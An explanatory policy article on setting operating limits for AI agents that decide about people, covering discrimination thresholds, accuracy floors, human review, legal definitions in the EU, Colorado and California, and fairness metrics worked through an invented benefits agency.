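# Operating limits for AI agents that make high-impact decisions: discrimination thresholds, minimum quality, transparency and mandatory human review

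## What are operating parameters for AI systems that decide about people?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or shapes enough to affect the outcome. Employers use such software to sort job applications, lenders to approve or refuse loans, insurers to settle claims, and public agencies to work out who qualifies for help. Operating parameters are limits on how such a system may behave. They set how many mistakes it may make, how far its results may differ between groups of people, what the organisation running it has to disclose, and which cases a person has to decide. They matter most for high-impact decisions, which have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Statutes tend to call these decisions "consequential" or "significant", and each statute has its own test.

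An older case from Arkansas shows the kind of problem that operating limits are meant to prevent. The state used an algorithm to set how many hours of home-based care people could get under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026), Kevin De Liban, who successfully sued the state, recalled that thousands of residents lost hours and that officials had not projected how large the cuts would be. He also said that for more than a year and a half, nobody on the staff could explain how the algorithm worked. This is only the winning side's account, but if it is right, officials had no figure to compare the results with and so could not tell whether the system had gone too far.

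### From scores to agents

Many automated decisions start with a score. Nevada's software for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main American food-aid scheme, assigns risk scores to potential errors in the caseload so that caseworkers can check the most likely ones first, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. Michigan's system flags inconsistencies before a case is approved, and the state says that its eligibility specialists remain responsible for every decision. Whether such a flag amounts to an automated decision depends on what the caseworker does with it. Kansas has gone further by having machines adjudicate some claims at its labour department, while staff concentrate on the cases that need judgment, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026).

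An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), acknowledges that there is no single agreed definition, but most definitions include planning and acting over several steps. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), from the DRCF, a forum of four British regulators, counts a system as an agent only if it uses the information it finds to plan and act.

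Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven agents that handle claims under 500 Australian dollars for food spoiled during a power cut. A planner starts the workflow, and another agent monitors data security. Others check the policy, confirm that there was a storm, look for fraud and calculate the payment. The last agent sends a summary of the others' work to an employee, who decides on the payment. The agents' part takes less than five minutes.

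*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In a benefits office, a system might predict that an applicant probably earns too much and recommend refusal. The decision is the refusal itself, and execution means sending the letter and stopping the payment. A scoring model makes the prediction and perhaps the recommendation. An agent can do all four, so a misread payslip can lead to a missed payment without anyone having looked at the file. In the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI*, a working group of officials describes governments moving from tools that support decisions to systems that act, with a person setting the goal and the boundaries rather than directing each step.

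How much harm an agent can do depends on what IMDA calls its action-space, the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow, and on its autonomy, the freedom it has to choose how to proceed. The two can come apart. An agent that may only read tax records can do little damage however freely it plans, while one that follows a strict script but can cancel payments may do a great deal. IMDA also distinguishes four levels of human involvement:

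- a person approves every action
- a person approves significant steps, such as making a payment
- a person approves only critical steps, or steps in when something fails
- nobody approves anything in advance, though someone may audit the actions later

An AI system that decides about people usually involves two organisations, a provider that builds or sells it and a deployer that uses it. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) describes how the European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides duties between them for systems it classes as high-risk. Providers carry most of the duties, including accuracy, technical documentation and instructions for use. Deployers must follow those instructions and monitor how the system performs. Agents complicate this division because the company that trained the underlying model may be a third party, and the DRCF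 warns that accountability can become fragmented among the companies involved. Each organisation also has incomplete information. A provider can test its product before selling it but does not see the deployer's applicants, and the deployer often cannot see the product's workings, which, Axios notes, many developers treat as proprietary.

### An invented benefits agency

The limits are easier to compare with fixed numbers. In this invented example, a benefits agency's AI agent decides 10,000 applications a month, 8,000 from people in Group A and 2,000 from people in Group B.

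| One month's applications | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Eligible | 5,760 | 1,400 | 7,160 |
| – rightly approved | 5,530 | 1,190 | 6,720 |
| – wrongly denied | 230 | 210 | 440 |
| Not eligible | 2,240 | 600 | 2,840 |
| – wrongly approved | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| – rightly denied | 2,170 | 590 | 2,760 |

The agent gets 9,480 of the 10,000 cases right, or 94.8%. Of its 520 mistakes, 440 are denials of people who qualify. Group B accounts for a fifth of the applicants and almost half of those wrongful denials.

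A real agency would not already have this table. Its records would show who was approved and who was not, but not which decisions were wrong. To fill in the "eligible" row, someone has to review the cases carefully, or at least a sample of them, and establish who was actually eligible. Blake recounts that Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud in its first two years. When the state reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings, it found that 93% did not involve fraud.

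### The five parts of an operating parameter

An operating parameter states a limit on the system's conduct together with everything needed to tell whether the system has kept to it. For the invented agency, one might look like this:

- The measure is the wrong-denial rate, the share of eligible people whom the system denies.
- The limit is 7%.
- The cases covered are all applications decided in a calendar month, for each group separately.
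- The evidence is a random sample of decided cases, which trained staff re-examine without seeing what the agent decided.
- The consequence of a breach is that the agent may not issue denials until the agency has found and fixed the fault.

Changing one part of an operating limit can change whether a system may keep running. The agent's wrong-denial rate is 6.1% across all applicants, which is within the limit. But the rate is 4.0% for Group A and 15% for Group B, more than twice what the limit allows. The agent could continue if the limit applied only to the overall rate, but it has to stop because the limit applies "for each group separately".

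American food aid has a real limit roughly like this one, though it applies to state programmes rather than software. It uses the payment error rate, which counts both overpayments and underpayments. Under a recent federal law, most states with a rate of 6% or more will eventually have to pay 5, 10 or 15% of the cost of benefits themselves, Blake reports. The national rate in fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%, and 35 states could have to pay based on that year's figures. But the main rate leaves out eligible people whom the state wrongly turned away, as a finance writer pointed out to Blake. The government measures those mistakes separately. A comparable count at the invented agency would include the 80 wrong approvals among 6,800 but none of the 440 wrongful denials. An agency that could lose money for wrong approvals but not for wrongful denials would have an obvious reason to refuse doubtful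 cases.

An AI system can handle many cases and appear useful without published evidence of its accuracy. Michigan's food-aid system carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, but officials have not disclosed how often it flags a case by mistake. *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union's Michigan branch has asked the state about its use of AI in the programme. The group wants to know what evidence there is that the technology works, particularly on complicated applications and those from people who speak English as a second language.

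A principle such as "be fair" has none of the five parts. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* lists eight principles for the insurer's AI. The non-discrimination principle commits the company to identifying, preventing and correcting bias, but does not specify how large a difference between customers would lead it to switch a system off. The same page also describes a much more specific practice in the food-spoilage scheme, where potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers. An outsider with access to the files could check that quickly. IMDA says that fairness, transparency and accountability still apply to agents but "need to be translated in practice".

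### Four kinds of limit, and how they interact

A discrimination threshold caps the difference in results between groups. One common measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the rate for the most favoured group. The invented agent approves 70% of Group A and 60% of Group B, so Group B's ratio is 0.86. A quality floor is the minimum performance a system must reach before it may make any decisions and must maintain afterwards. Transparency duties define what information each party must receive, such as reasons for applicants and records for regulators. Mandatory human review requires escalation, which means handing a case to a person with the authority to decide it.

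Changing one of these parameters affects the others, so they are hard to set one at a time with a different team responsible for each. For example, the agency could reduce both wrongful denials and the difference between groups, without changing the agent, by requiring a person to check every denial. Staff would then review 3,200 cases a month. If they corrected half of the wrongful denials in each group and made no new mistakes, the number of eligible people refused would fall from 440 to 220. Group B's wrong-denial rate would drop from 15% to 7.5%, and the impact ratio would rise from 0.86 to 0.91.

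Reviewers may correct a smaller share of the mistakes in one group, perhaps because more of its documents are in another language. Suppose they correct half the mistakes in Group A but only a fifth in Group B. Total wrongful denials still fall to 283, and the impact ratio rises slightly to 0.87. But eligible people in Group B, who were just under four times as likely as those in Group A to be refused, are now six times as likely. The review rule has made the agency fairer if the measure it had written down was the impact ratio, but less fair if it was the relative rate of wrongful denials.

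Escalation also affects what a quality floor means, because an agent that hands over all its difficult cases will look more accurate on the easy ones that remain without having improved. Whoever sets the floor must therefore specify whether it applies to the agent alone or to the agent and the reviewers together. Disclosing the reasons for a refusal also helps people appeal, and successful appeals reveal some of the errors that the agency would otherwise have to look for.

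Human review also depends on having enough reviewers. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture described human oversight that way after staff reductions. IMDA likewise considers continuous oversight of everything agents do impractical at scale. If there aren't enough staff to meet a review requirement, reviewers will probably spend less time on each file, and the assumption that they catch half the mistakes becomes hard to defend.

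### A number or "appropriate accuracy"

Lawmakers can write a limit as a rule, such as "deny no more than 7% of eligible applicants", or as a standard, such as "be appropriately accurate". The AI Act uses a standard. Its Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy" and gives no figure. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) explains that the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The European Commission has told the bodies drafting technical standards to read "accuracy" here as the system's ability to do its job, not the percentage of correct answers.

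*Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyzes the economics of this choice in law, distinguishing rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a court or regulator decides afterwards what a standard required. Rules usually cost more to write, but standards tend to cost more to follow and enforce, because people have to predict what a standard will require and someone later has to judge what they did. People are also more likely to comply with a rule when they can find out at low cost what it requires.

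By that reasoning, numerical limits suit a system like the invented agency's. It makes 120,000 decisions a year in much the same way, so the work of setting a limit is spread over many cases. Staff can check compliance every month, and a regulator can establish a breach without first having to argue about what "appropriate" means.

However, a precise threshold can still be wrong for a particular case. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes, about laws that use thresholds to decide which AI developers to regulate, that most risks vary continuously while a threshold draws a sharp boundary. Similarly, a wrong-denial rate of 6.9% is little different for applicants from one of 7.1%. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues object more fundamentally that a figure means little until someone has chosen the metrics, decided how to weigh them against each other and found representative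 data to measure them on. Only then can anyone sensibly decide what threshold is good enough. They give the example of an app that claims to detect melanoma, a rare skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. A program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well on the general population. The right threshold also depends on how the system is used. An app that replaces a dermatologist's check-up has to outperform the dermatologist, while one that supplements visits to a family doctor may not need to. They conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work across everything the Act covers.

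They are persuasive about a statute that has to cover skin cancer, school admissions and policing at once, but that doesn't mean a single deployer with a single use should go without a numerical threshold. Open wording also has a drawback. In most cases providers assess their own compliance with the Act, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the coming technical standards to deal mainly with procedure, leaving the hard choices to providers and eventually to enforcement agencies. It may therefore be years before anyone challenges a provider that picks a flattering metric.

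A law could combine the two forms by keeping the general standard and requiring each deployer to set its own figures in advance, with reasons that a regulator can reject. The benefits agency would then have to publish its 7% figure, and explain why it did not choose 3%, before the agent decided its first case. The Act already requires providers to document and justify the metrics they used, and to report accuracy for the particular groups on whom they intend the system to be used. The DRCF also wants clear thresholds for when an agent must seek human approval.

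## Which decisions count as high-impact, and when has an AI system made one?

Whoever writes a limit on an AI system has to define which decisions it covers. Laws on automated decisions mostly base this on how serious the decision is for the person and how much the system contributed to it. These two factors are independent. Software that chooses which advert someone sees makes that decision alone, but little depends on it. Ending someone's housing benefit is a serious decision, but a spell-checker used on the letter contributes almost nothing to it.

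### How serious is the decision?

The EU, Colorado and California all start from a list of sectors. Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement, and specifies particular uses within each. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive, and changing it requires a further legal act. These draft guidelines are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

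Colorado's law is the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). It covers any "consequential decision", meaning a decision, determination or action about a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or pay in one of seven domains. California's privacy regulator uses the term "significant decision" for one that provides or denies certain services and opportunities, and PYMNTS quotes its list. The three lists differ quite a lot:

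| Decision about | EU, Annex III | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring an employee | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Choosing a self-employed worker | Listed | Not listed | Listed |
| A loan | Creditworthiness and credit scores | Listed | Listed |
| Insurance | Life and health, for risk and price | Listed, but insurers under the state's own insurance rules count as compliant | Not listed |
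| Public benefits | Listed | Listed | Not listed |
| A home | Social housing, or a credit score used for housing | Listed | Listed |
| Healthcare | Eligibility for public services, emergency triage | Listed, but bodies under federal health-privacy law are largely exempt | Listed |

The EU's list would cover the invented benefits agency. California's rules would not, since they regulate businesses and do not mention benefits. Colorado lists public benefits, but its duties apply to "a person doing business in Colorado", and it is debatable whether that includes a public agency.

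A list of sectors takes in small matters along with grave ones. Colorado's insurance domain includes the settling of claims, so refusing someone 40 dollars for spoiled food would be a consequential decision there. The act does exclude low-stakes and routine decisions, but only if they do not materially influence eligibility, denial, price or access, and refusing a claim obviously does. (An insurer would in practice answer to the state's insurance rules instead.)

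Lists also miss some high-impact decisions. Annex III covers life and health insurance but not home insurance, so an AI system could reject a claim for a burnt-down house without being high-risk under that list. Colorado's act excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, so it might not cover a fraud detector like Michigan's MiDAS, despite the number of people MiDAS wrongly accused. The European Commission, by contrast, considers software that flags benefit applications for a fraud investigation high-risk even if a case handler then takes over, because the flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal.

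A list lets deployers check whether their case counts as high-impact before they start. A general test of seriousness would cover the burnt-down house, but in many ordinary cases deployers would have to guess whether the test was met.

### Reversibility and the number of people affected

Canada grades decisions by their effects. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the federal government first issued in 2019, sorts the systems that federal departments use into four impact levels. The levels depend on how far a decision affects things like people's rights, health and economic interests, and on how lasting the effect is:

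- Level I: little or no impact, brief and reversible. The system may decide without direct human involvement.
- Level II: moderate impact, short-term and probably reversible. The system may still decide without direct human involvement.
- Level III: high impact, ongoing and difficult to reverse. People must intervene at specific points, and a person must make the final decision.
- Level IV: very high impact, irreversible and permanent. The requirements for human involvement are the same as at Level III.

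Reversibility is a sensible reason to treat two decisions in the same sector differently, but it is easy to overstate. If the invented agency wrongly refuses a claim in June, it can pay the arrears in July, but the applicant may have lost their flat in between. A right of appeal does not reverse a decision for people who never use it. In the Arkansas case, restoring the hours of home care later could not make up for the care people had already missed. Article 7 of the AI Act makes reversibility one of the criteria for adding uses to Annex III, but does not allow the Commission to treat harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. A deployer that wants a lower level because its decisions are reversible should probably have to show how many wrong decisions it has reversed, and how quickly.

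The number of people affected also matters, because an agent can repeat one error across many cases. A caseworker who misunderstands the income rules gets only her own files wrong, while an agent with the same fault applies it to all 10,000 applications in a month. That justifies more testing and closer monitoring of large systems. But small scale isn't a reason to exempt a system, because a wrongful refusal harms an applicant just as much when there are only 50 applicants. It seems best to use a list of sectors to decide whether a system is covered, and then reversibility and scale to decide how strict its limits should be.

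### How much did the system contribute?

The oldest of these tests is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Verfassungsblog (2023) lists its three conditions: a decision must be about an individual, rest solely on automated processing, and either have legal effects or significantly affect the person. Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies, such as the person's consent or necessity for a contract, as the National Law Review explains. Because of the word "solely", a company could apparently avoid this prohibition easily by having an employee sign off whatever the software produces.

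The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to meet their payment commitments, and banks use the scores. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. It rejected SCHUFA's argument that only the bank made a decision, by granting or refusing the loan. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* notes that in this case the bank almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

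The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's final step counted as the decision, a bank employee's involvement could take that step outside Article 22, while SCHUFA would still say it had decided nothing. The applicant would then be unable to enforce Article 22 against either company. Since the ruling, a provider can be the decision-maker even if it never deals with the applicant.

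The Court gave no figure for "strongly", and the rate at which people follow a system is ambiguous evidence unless we know how often the system is wrong. Suppose staff at the invented agency have to sign each of the agent's 3,200 monthly denials, of which 2,760 are right. A perfect reviewer would confirm 86% of the denials, so staff who confirm 99% are clearly relying on the agent. But if the agent were almost always right, a careful reviewer would confirm 99% too.

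California's regulations look at what the reviewer does. They apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, a definition that Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* calls relatively narrow. A system substantially replaces people only if the decision involves no human. To count as human involvement, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*, a reviewer must:

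- be able to interpret and use the system's output
- consider and analyse that output together with other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision

The rules don't cover a decision if the business's reviewers do all this, so Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* describes human involvement as a carve-out. This gives businesses a reason to employ real reviewers, and someone who merely clicks through a queue doesn't meet the test. But the business is the first to judge whether its own reviewers meet it, and an outsider would struggle to prove that a reviewer did not analyse a file.

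Colorado's act has a much lower threshold. It applies when a system "materially influences" a decision, which means that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. If a loan officer weighs a risk score against the applicant's payslips and the score affects the decision, Colorado's rules apply but California's do not. The phrase probably needs clarifying, and the attorney general may adopt rules with examples and presumptions to do so.

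The AI Act also has a test of contribution, in the exceptions under Article 6(3). A provider may treat a listed system as not high-risk if the system is intended only to do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate documents
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's completed assessment unless someone properly reviews it
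- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing files

The provider decides for itself whether an exception applies, but has to document its assessment and register the system in an EU database. No exception applies if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate characteristics such as their economic situation, health or behaviour. Many systems that decide about benefits therefore cannot use the exceptions. For example, an agent that infers from bank records that an applicant probably earns too much is evaluating that person's economic situation.

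Adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the EU's high-risk list. The European Commission reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for, although it can help show that the system's task is procedural or preparatory. Providers must also assess a system's intended purpose before putting it on the market, so classification comes before the system makes any decision. For agents built on general-purpose models, the Commission warns that a provider cannot rely on terms of service that exclude high-risk uses if its sales material promotes them. An agency that turns a general assistant into a benefits assessor may also take on the provider's duties.

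### Ranking, summarising and delaying

Suppose an agent ranks 300 job applicants and a recruiter reads the top 20 files. This use is high-risk in the EU because the European Commission considers it enough that a ranking appreciably influences the process, even if recruiters are free to ignore it. Colorado's definition explicitly mentions ranking. Under California's test, the answer differs between the two groups of applicants. The recruiter considered the top 20 files along with other information, but nobody looked at the other 280, so it is hard to see any human involvement in rejecting them. A court that followed SCHUFA could well reason the same way about Article 22. Anyone setting limits for a ranking agent therefore needs to know how far down the list people read.

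The order in which software ranks applications can matter even when staff eventually open every file. The European Commission's list of high-risk examples includes software that prioritises applications for income support, because it affects when people get the money. The Colorado General Assembly excluded administrative routing and workflow management only where they do not materially influence access.

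Rules on high-impact decisions usually don't cover an agent that only summarises files. Colorado excludes tools that people use solely to summarise, organise or translate information for human review. The European Commission would exempt software that summarises medical reports for a case handler, provided the case handler also reviews the relevant information in the reports before deciding. It would not exempt a chatbot that answers the case handler's legal questions about a particular claim, because those answers materially influence the decision.

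The exemption for summaries makes sense only if people also read the original reports. A caseworker who reads only the summary won't learn about a doctor's letter it left out, and in that case the summary has decided the claim as much as a low score would. An agency could check for this by giving the same sample of cases to two groups of staff, one with the summaries and one with the full files, and comparing their decisions. If the decisions differ much more than they do between two groups who both read the full files, the agent is influencing decisions as well as preparing cases.

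Delay is harder to classify because the agent may never refuse anyone. Suppose the invented agency's agent asks an applicant for a payslip, files it under the wrong heading and asks for it again. It moves the claim to another queue and sends a reminder two days before the deadline. Each step looks routine, but the claim lapses without anyone having refused it.

Article 22 requires a decision about the individual, and it is uncertain whether a court would find one in a string of reminders. Colorado's definition of a consequential decision includes an "action", which makes the reminders easier to include, but a court that considered each step separately could exclude them all under the exclusions for routing and workflow. The rights to an explanation and to human review also depend on an "adverse outcome", which the act defines as a decision that, for example, denies or restricts something,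 so a lapsed claim may not qualify.

The European Commission would handle this case better, by assessing an agent's linked actions as a whole when together they serve a high-risk purpose. Returning an incomplete form to an applicant could by itself be exempt as a narrow procedural task, but not if the form-checker were part of an agent whose combined actions influence who gets benefits.

A deployer can close the gap in its own limits by counting every lapsed claim as a denial. Suppose the invented agency decides 10,000 applications in a month and lets another 200 lapse, 150 of them from eligible people. Counting those 150 as wrong denials raises the overall wrong-denial rate from 6.1% to 8.1%, above the 7% limit. If the agency leaves them out, the agent's figures improve whenever the agent lets a doubtful claim lapse instead of refusing it.

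### When the definitions start to apply

Article 22 and Canada's directive already apply, but as of December 2026 the other definitions are not yet in effect. Businesses in California must comply with the rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027, and Colorado's act covers decisions made from the same day. The Colorado act, approved on 14 May 2026, repeals and replaces the provisions of the state's 2024 AI act and drops the earlier duty to protect people from algorithmic discrimination.

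The EU's rules for Annex III uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in technical standards and national supervision and a heavier compliance burden than expected. The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets the new date as 2 December 2027. High-risk systems already in use by then do not have to comply unless their design changes significantly later, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the invented agency were in the EU, switched its agent on in August 2027 and left the design alone, the agent could decide 360,000 applications before the Act's high-risk requirements applied to it.

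## How can differences between groups be measured, and where can a limit be set?

The simplest way to compare groups is to look only at their approval rates. The impact ratio does this by dividing the lower rate by the higher one. In the invented benefits agency, approval rates of 70% and 60% give a ratio of 0.86. The best-known limit is the four-fifths rule from American employment guidelines, which treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination. The agency passes this test.

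Calculating an impact ratio takes no information about who was actually eligible. That makes it cheap, but it also limits what it can show. Another agency might find that 70% of Group A and 60% of Group B are eligible, decide every case correctly and report the same 0.86. To distinguish the two agencies, we need measures that use the "eligible" row of the table:

| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
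|---|---|---:|---:|
| Approval rate | approvals ÷ applicants | 70% | 60% |
| Wrong-denial rate | wrongful denials ÷ eligible applicants | 4.0% | 15% |
| Wrong share of denials | wrongful denials ÷ all denials | 9.6% | 26% |
| Wrong-approval rate | wrongful approvals ÷ ineligible applicants | 3.1% | 1.7% |

An agent that made no mistakes would approve 72% of Group A and 70% of Group B, for an impact ratio of 0.97. So two points of the ten-point gap between the actual approval rates reflect a difference in eligibility, and the agent's mistakes account for the other eight.

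The wrong-denial rate is the probability that an eligible applicant will be denied. The wrong share of denials is the proportion of denials that are mistaken, which a reviewer can use to estimate how many errors to expect in a batch of refusals. The wrong-denial rate seems the better basis for a limit when people have a right to the benefit. For fraud accusations like those from Michigan's MiDAS, the share of accusations that are wrong probably matters more.

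The result also depends on whether the ratio compares approvals or refusals. If an agency approves 98% of one group and 92% of another, the impact ratio is 0.94, well above the 0.8 limit, but the agency refuses the second group four times as often. No group with an approval rate of 80% or more can fail the four-fifths rule.

### Telling a real gap from chance

Some difference between groups will arise by chance. A common check is the z statistic, which divides the gap between two rates by its standard error, or how much the gap typically varies by chance when the underlying rates are equal. Statisticians usually call a gap significant if z is above 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

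The agency approves 68% of all applicants, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.68 × 0.32 × (1/8,000 + 1/2,000)), or 0.0117. Dividing the gap of 0.10 by the standard error gives a z of about 8.6. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap, even though the agency passes the four-fifths rule.

If a small office approves 28 of 40 applicants in Group A and 5 of 10 in Group B, the approval rates are 70% and 50%, so the ratio is 0.71 and the office fails. But z is only about 1.2, so a gap this large could easily be due to chance. One more approval in Group B would raise the ratio to 0.86.

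Statistical significance depends on the number of cases, so it can't replace a limit on the size of the gap. With the agency's monthly caseload, a gap of about 2.3 points is significant. Over a year, even the agent that made no mistakes would fail a significance test, because its two-point gap would have a z-score of about 6. A limit should therefore specify both how large a gap is too large and how much evidence is needed to act.

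### Why no system can pass every test

The classic dispute over fairness measures concerned COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true, and that the first followed from the second given the data. The four quantities involved are tied together by an identity:

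FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In her study a "positive" is a high-risk rating. The equivalent at the agency is a denial, which gives the symbols these meanings:

- p is the base rate, the share of a group who really are ineligible.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of denials that are right, so 1 − PPV is the wrong share of denials.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of ineligible people whom the agent approves.
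- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of eligible people whom the agent denies, which is the wrong-denial rate.

The agency's figures fit:

- Group A: 0.28/0.72 × 0.0958/0.9042 × 0.969 = 0.040
- Group B: 0.30/0.70 × 0.2625/0.7375 × 0.983 = 0.150

The identity holds for any table of this kind. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must also differ. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. With equal PPV and FNR, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the rate for White defendants.

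Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for systems that give a probability rather than a yes or no. They set three conditions. Among people with a score of 30%, for example, about 30% in each group should turn out to be positive. People who are truly positive should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who are truly negative. A system can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires near-perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof applies however the scores are produced, so replacing the software with caseworkers would not avoid the problem.

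Anyone who sets a limit therefore has to choose which measure takes priority, and state that choice before seeing the results. However, the impossibility results don't make every gap unavoidable, because the size of the forced trade-off depends on how far apart the base rates are. At the agency they are 28% and 30%. If Group B had the same PPV and FNR as Group A, its wrong-denial rate would be 4.4% according to the identity. The difference in base rates therefore accounts for 0.4 points of the 11-point gap, and the agency would have to find another explanation for the rest.

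The same calculation helps in setting the limit. If staff re-examined every case and the wrong-denial rates were 4.0% and 4.4%, chance would move the gap by no more than about 1.2 points in 19 months out of 20. A limit of two points would then allow for both the difference in eligibility and chance variation. If staff re-examined only a sample, as is more likely, the agency would need to set a higher limit or combine several months of data.

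### Intersecting and small groups

A system can treat men and women alike on average, and still treat the women in one ethnic group badly. Suppose half the eligible people in each of the agency's groups are women, and the 440 wrongful denials fall like this:

| Wrongful denials among eligible people | Women | Men |
|---|---:|---:|
| Group A | 52 of 2,880 (1.8%) | 178 of 2,880 (6.2%) |
| Group B | 168 of 700 (24%) | 42 of 700 (6.0%) |
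| Both groups | 220 of 3,580 (6.1%) | 220 of 3,580 (6.1%) |

A comparison by sex shows no gap, while a comparison by group shows 15% for Group B, which understates the problem for women in that group and makes the men look worse off than they are. Real systems can behave like this. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones.

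Checking every combination of characteristics soon produces groups too small to measure reliably. Keita and colleagues' experiment had two genders and six ethnic groups, which makes twelve combinations. Suppose one of these subgroups has 20 eligible applicants a month and the agent wrongly refuses three of them. That is 15%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 36%, so it's unclear whether the agent has exceeded its 7% limit. A year at the same rate would narrow the range to between 11% and 20%, but by then the agent would have wrongly refused 36 people. For groups this small, re-examining every denial is probably better than waiting for a reliable percentage.

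Small groups can also lose out when a provider improves its product. *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (2026) tested language models that predicted housing placements from social workers' case notes, and found that further training on unbalanced data could widen the gaps between subgroups even as overall accuracy rose.

### When nobody knows the right answer

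Every measure except the approval rate depends on knowing what the right decision was. Suppose the staff who re-examine the agency's cases share the agent's mistaken view of a foreign payslip, and so confirm half of Group B's wrongful denials. They would find 105 mistakes among 1,295 apparently eligible people and report a wrong-denial rate of 8.1%, although the true rate would still be 15%.

The recorded outcome may also differ from the one that matters. Kleinberg and colleagues describe COMPAS as predicting future arrest, which is not the same as future crime. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that group's base rate of offending will look higher than it is, and a tool that predicts arrests accurately will seem fair.

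Lenders also face what statisticians call the selective labels problem. They learn whether the people they approved repaid, but not whether the people they refused would have. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops statistical tests for this situation. A benefits agency is less affected because it can reopen a refused claim and check the evidence. Where outcomes are missing or doubtful, the impact ratio becomes somewhat more attractive because it doesn't incorporate earlier mistakes about who deserved what.

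### What tests of language models have found

Researchers can avoid the question of who was eligible by giving a model the same file twice and changing only a detail that signals group membership. Any consistent difference in the results must then come from that detail. These paired tests detect direct bias well, but they can miss other causes of unequal results. If the agency's agent misreads payslips in another language, swapping the names on otherwise identical files will not reveal the problem.

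*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested each of 14 models on 24,024 pairs of job candidates who differed only in having a typically Black or typically White name. The models answered yes or no to offering a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and several favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points (Llama-3.1-8B). Among OpenAI's models, the gap went from 2.12 points in favour of White names in GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.61 in favour of Black names in GPT-4o-mini, and then to roughly zero in GPT-5.4-mini. Model version clearly matters, but the study tested only one older model.

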